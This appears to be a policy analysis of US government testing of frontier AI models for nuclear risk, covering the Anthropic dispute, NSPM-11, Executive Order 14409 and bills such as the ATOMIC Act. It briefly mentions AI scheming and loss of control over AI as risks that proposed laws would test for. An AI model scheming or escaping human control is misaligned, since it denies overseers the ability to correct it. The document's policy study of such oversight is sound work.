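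In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling even though Congress had described the threats it meant. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

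### Whether NNSA resumed testing

By late August, the government had complied with Lin's injunction for more than five months. Its lawyers had argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. NNSA's stop-work orders were therefore probably no longer in force, which would have allowed testing to resume. There is no public confirmation that testing resumed, and no date for a new evaluation.

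If NNSA resumed testing Claude as soon as Lin issued the injunction, it lost a little over three weeks. That is short compared with the year it had already spent red-teaming Claude, but it is most of the 30 days that NSM-25 allowed for a first evaluation. If it never resumed, it has missed every Claude model released since, including some far more capable than those it is known to have tested.

The government returned to working with Anthropic on cybersecurity. Lin writes that the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defending computer systems, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, NSA and NASA began using Mythos around the same time. NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending its decision to blacklist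 Anthropic.

Officials were evidently willing to work with Anthropic again when its model could do something they wanted. NNSA had less of this practical benefit to gain from testing Claude, because a successful safety test may produce only a warning or a reassuring result that nobody outside the government sees. Lin's account of the work on Mythos doesn't mention NNSA or nuclear testing.

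## The task since 2025 in presidential directives and bills in Congress

President Trump signed two directives on AI in June 2026. Neither publicly orders NNSA to test models for nuclear risk, and the second replaced NSM-25, which did. NNSA still has the legal power to do the testing, an agreement with the Commerce Department that gives it the lead, and a budget that can pay for it, but it no longer has a public order with deadlines.

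### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order with Executive Order 14148 on his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, he told senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But he left NSM-25 in force for another 16 months. NNSA's testing imposed no obligations on companies, so it didn't conflict with a policy of removing rules for them.

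The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race, mainly with China, and called for fewer regulatory barriers. It also put the Commerce Department's CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with agencies that have expertise in nuclear and other weapons. NSM-25 had excluded nuclear risk from Commerce's tests. The plan set priorities but did not amend that memorandum, so the Energy Department formally kept the nuclear lead. However, the two documents divided the work differently.

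*US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reports that CAISI has since signed agreements giving it access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI* attributes the policy change to the risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, above all large-scale cyberattacks.

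These agreements could help NNSA, because Commerce negotiates access for both departments under their 2024 agreement. If the terms, which aren't public, allow it, NNSA could test models from five companies without negotiating with any of them.

### Executive Order 14409 and tests of hacking ability

Trump signed the first of the June directives, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

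The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. He didn't name the Energy Department, though it could be among the "other agencies" that the lead agencies may involve.

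A model that knew a lot about nuclear weapons but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered model. This gap may matter little in practice, since the most capable models tend to be good at both. A bigger problem for NNSA is that the order doesn't provide for nuclear testers to use the early access, and it lets companies set conditions on how the government uses their models.

A White House official said on 3 August that the tests were final, but didn't explain what they measure or how the government will report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, will learn the details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain them (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI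 focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the final version covers nuclear questions, but everything officials have disclosed is about hacking.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. The government might also require a developer to suspend access if a test for nuclear risk produced alarming results, although no official has announced such a policy.

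### What NSPM-11 asks of the Energy Department

On 5 June, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". Most of the new memorandum is about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster, and making sure no supplier can switch off or alter a system they depend on. The public text doesn't contain the words "nuclear" or "radiological".

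The Energy Department has six tasks:

| Section | What Trump ordered | Energy's part | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(b) | Roadmap for advanced computing, including high-security facilities and an AI test range | Coordinates with the White House offices that lead | 3 September 2026 |
| 4(c) | Partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI from theft and copying | Leads with the Pentagon, NSA and the intelligence director | 3 October 2026 |
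| 4(d) | Use of AI for national security through the Genesis Mission | Leads | No date |
| 4(f) | Exchanges for sharing data and models across secure systems | Leads with the same three | 3 October 2026 |
| 5(b) | Reserve of AI experts from outside government | Advises | 3 October 2026 |
| 5(e) | Strategy for managing AI risk and baseline security practices | Coordinates with the agencies that lead | 3 October 2026 |

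Section 4(c) comes closest to covering tests of AI models for nuclear risk, because the partnerships may include "joint AI red-team exercises". But the partnerships are meant to keep adversaries from stealing or copying American AI, so a red team would probably spend more time attacking a company's defenses than asking its model about weapons. NNSA could also use such a partnership to ask nuclear questions, but Trump didn't require it to.

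The test range and the model exchanges could also help, because a shared secure facility might make up for some of NNSA's limited computing power, but the test range depends on money from Congress.

NSPM-11 requires a lot of testing, but mostly of AI that the government uses. The NSA and the director of national intelligence have to propose standard methods for this testing, and the Energy Department has no part in that task. The methods are meant to show whether a system is secure and works as intended, so a model could pass every test and still help someone with a weapons project.

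*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, writes that Biden sent frontier model testing through a civilian standards body and that Trump is bringing it into the security agencies. That fairly describes the change for cyberattack testing, but NSM-25 had already given nuclear testing to a security agency. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in policy for the national security agencies. For NNSA's testing, however, the change is considerable, because the agency no longer has a public 30-day limit for a first evaluation or a public duty to help report to the President every year.

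Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, a rule widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and he listed "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible reasons. NNSA could therefore ask to keep testing a company's models after the government stops buying from it, which Trump's February order against Anthropic didn't publicly allow.

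NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by 3 September 2026. There is no public confirmation that the White House finished it. The annex could assign nuclear testing to NNSA, possibly in more detail than NSM-25 did. But Biden had assigned the task openly, and the Energy Department still advertises it on its website, so the White House had little reason to hide the assignment itself. Its absence from the public text suggests that nuclear testing wasn't a priority for the White House when it issued NSPM-11, but is much weaker evidence that the testing stopped.

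### NNSA's remaining authority and money

The Energy Department's 2024 agreement with Commerce is the clearest remaining public assignment of the testing task. It predates NSM-25 and relies on the two departments' own legal powers, so it probably isn't part of the "associated guidance" that Trump rescinded. But either department can leave the agreement at short notice.

NNSA also has broader authority under the laws that set its missions and give the department control over Restricted Data. NSPM-11 expressly leaves that authority unchanged. These laws allow NNSA to test an AI model whose developer cooperates, but don't specifically require it to.

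The department's budget requests for 2026 and 2027 both include AI testing, but a request shows only what officials plan. Since the published figures don't separate AI from the rest of the Nuclear Threat Science program, NNSA could cut the testing and spend the money on other work without anyone outside noticing.

Congress could require the testing through the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for NNSA as well as the Pentagon. Nguyen wants lawmakers to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into defense and intelligence legislation and to fund independent evaluation. That would make the government's tests of its own AI harder to cancel, but it wouldn't restore NNSA's nuclear task, because the public part of NSPM-11 doesn't include one.

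An earlier attempt to put the department's AI work into law shows the risk of relying on a president's order. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, which senators proposed in 2024, cites section 4.1(b) of Biden's order in its findings as a reason for the department to lead on AI testbeds. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and Trump revoked the order 17 days later.

### Three proposals involving the Energy Department

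Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would set up a general AI testing program in the Energy Department. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, proposed the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, which would direct NNSA to set up a program limited to nuclear risks. In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the national laboratories help other agencies write a scale of AI hazards.

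| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | ATOMIC Act | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government would examine | Loss of control, use as a weapon, deception, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs | Nuclear risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Compulsory? | Yes, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes, for developers of the most advanced models |
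| Who decides | The Energy Secretary runs the tests and recommends permanent rules to Congress | NNSA runs the tests, and the department advises Congress on further laws | Federal agencies set hazard levels, and federal examiners check the safeguards |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None in the sponsors' summary | Civil liability and penalties, in the part on defense AI |
| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee | Introduced in the House on 27 July 2026 | A policy outline, not a bill |

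#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Under this bill, the Energy Secretary could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused couldn't legally release the model, and one that broke the rule for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. NNSA now gets a company's weights only if the company agrees.

The bill would require developers to take part in the program but not to pass a test. If a developer handed over everything the department asked for, the bill wouldn't stop it from releasing its model, even after an alarming report. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the process "pre-market approvals", which overstates what the text requires. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the department would have to use what it learned to propose a permanent system, which could include licensing. The program would end after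 seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill doesn't mention nuclear weapons, which would fall under the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns AI into a weapon. The department would also have to study whether AI erodes civil liberties and healthy labor markets, subjects about which a weapons laboratory has no special knowledge.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill addresses one weakness of NNSA's current tests, which is that NNSA has to judge its own methods. The bill would have the department arrange classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible. It would also require that each company get a formal report that "clearly identifies" the risks in its model. For a nuclear test, that requirement would conflict with the law on Restricted Data, which the bill doesn't change.

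Biometric Update expects civil liberties groups and industry to question why an energy agency, rather than a new independent commission, should have this power. The argument for the department is that it already has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience in national security research. That is a good reason to have it run nuclear tests, but a weaker reason to have it test AI's effect on jobs. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* instead asks Congress to make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

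The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, supports the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that the government badly needs the knowledge of AI capabilities that the tests would provide, and praises the bill for considering even nationalization as a response to superintelligence. For supporters like MIRI, nuclear testing is a small part of the program. If Congress gave the department one budget for the whole program, nuclear specialists would have to compete for money with people studying loss of control over AI.

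#### The ATOMIC Act

Maloy and Jacobs's bill is closer to what NNSA already does. Maloy said in *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (Deseret News, 2026) that people in different parts of the government are already evaluating such risks. The bill would formalize that work.

It defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include producing technical help likely to serve someone unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon or acquiring nuclear material. Covering material is sensible because getting it is the main obstacle for terrorists. Producing Restricted Data would also count as an incident, and only the Energy Department could say with authority when that had happened. Other incidents include losing control of nuclear weapons or facilities, and scheming by an AI system in connection with them.

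Deseret News's list of incidents doesn't mention radiological devices, so a program that followed it closely could miss dirty bombs. Jacobs promoted the bill by citing Three Mile Island, a 1979 reactor accident, but testing whether a chatbot gives away weapons secrets would not help prevent another such accident.

The sponsors say the bill would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Deseret News reports that a company could also qualify based on how much computation it used in training. These companies would have to give the government secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. Without a penalty, though, a company might decide it had little to lose by refusing.

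The most useful change might be that Congress would see the results. NSM-25 required a yearly assessment for the President. The ATOMIC Act would require the Energy Department to report to Congress within a year and update the report annually for the program's seven years. Even if much of the report were classified, members of Congress with access could ask which models NNSA had tested and whether any company had refused.

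Asked whether the bill would slow innovation, Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, said that research isn't the same as "putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss restrictions later. This is a fair answer about the bill, though a company might still worry that the research will be used to justify restrictions.

Deseret News also asked whether smaller, less well-known companies might be the greater danger. Caprio brought up DeepSeek, a Chinese company that he said had learned from American models' answers to millions of questions. The bill might not cover such a developer, because copying a larger model's abilities may take much less money and computation, which could keep the developer below both thresholds. NNSA could still test the model if its weights were public, but the bill wouldn't require the developer to cooperate.

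#### The November 2026 framework

The framework bases its hazard scale partly on the Energy Department's system, which sorts nuclear facilities into categories with safeguards for each. The agencies would check the AI version against real incidents and publish it within six months. The idea is attractive because no directive so far has set a level of nuclear danger that requires anyone to act.

The department categorizes many nuclear facilities by how much radioactive material they hold, which staff can measure. The comparison with AI models is limited because a model's danger depends on uplift, which testers can't measure as directly.

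Publishing a nuclear hazard level could also reveal that a model had become more useful for weapons work. If NNSA moved a model from level 2 to level 4 on a five-level scale, anyone reading the announcement might start looking for the answers that caused the change. The agencies could hide the nuclear change by publishing one level for all dangers combined, but customers and other companies would then be unable to tell whether the problem was nuclear, biological or something else.

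Federal examiners would work inside the companies as models are built, with full access to test the safeguards. This would be much faster than waiting for a finished model to reach a classified computer. But examiners for nuclear risk would need clearances and weapons knowledge, so the laboratories would probably have to lend their own staff.

### Rival proposals in Congress

Other lawmakers would give the main role to bodies other than the Energy Department. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks on letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would provide for testing before public release and set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Representative Jay Obernolte's *The Frontier Act* (U.S. Congress) would have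 licensed private organizations carry out assessments.

Any of these could work for risks that specialists can study openly, but for nuclear weapons, the Commerce Secretary, the board or a private organization would still need the Energy Department to grade the answers. A developer could fairly ask how to prove it took reasonable steps when the government won't tell it which answers are dangerous.

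Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate on 16 September to argue that voluntary agreements reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want independent testing to be mandatory. NNSA's experience supports them on access, since it has needed companies' consent for access to every proprietary model. But the government can also end a voluntary arrangement, as it did when it stopped working with Anthropic in February 2026. A law that bound only developers wouldn't have prevented that, so Congress would also have to require NNSA to carry out the tests.

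The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the ATOMIC Act, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), lists one cosponsor and no action since the bill was introduced. In September, the IAPP thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November election. Both the ATOMIC Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
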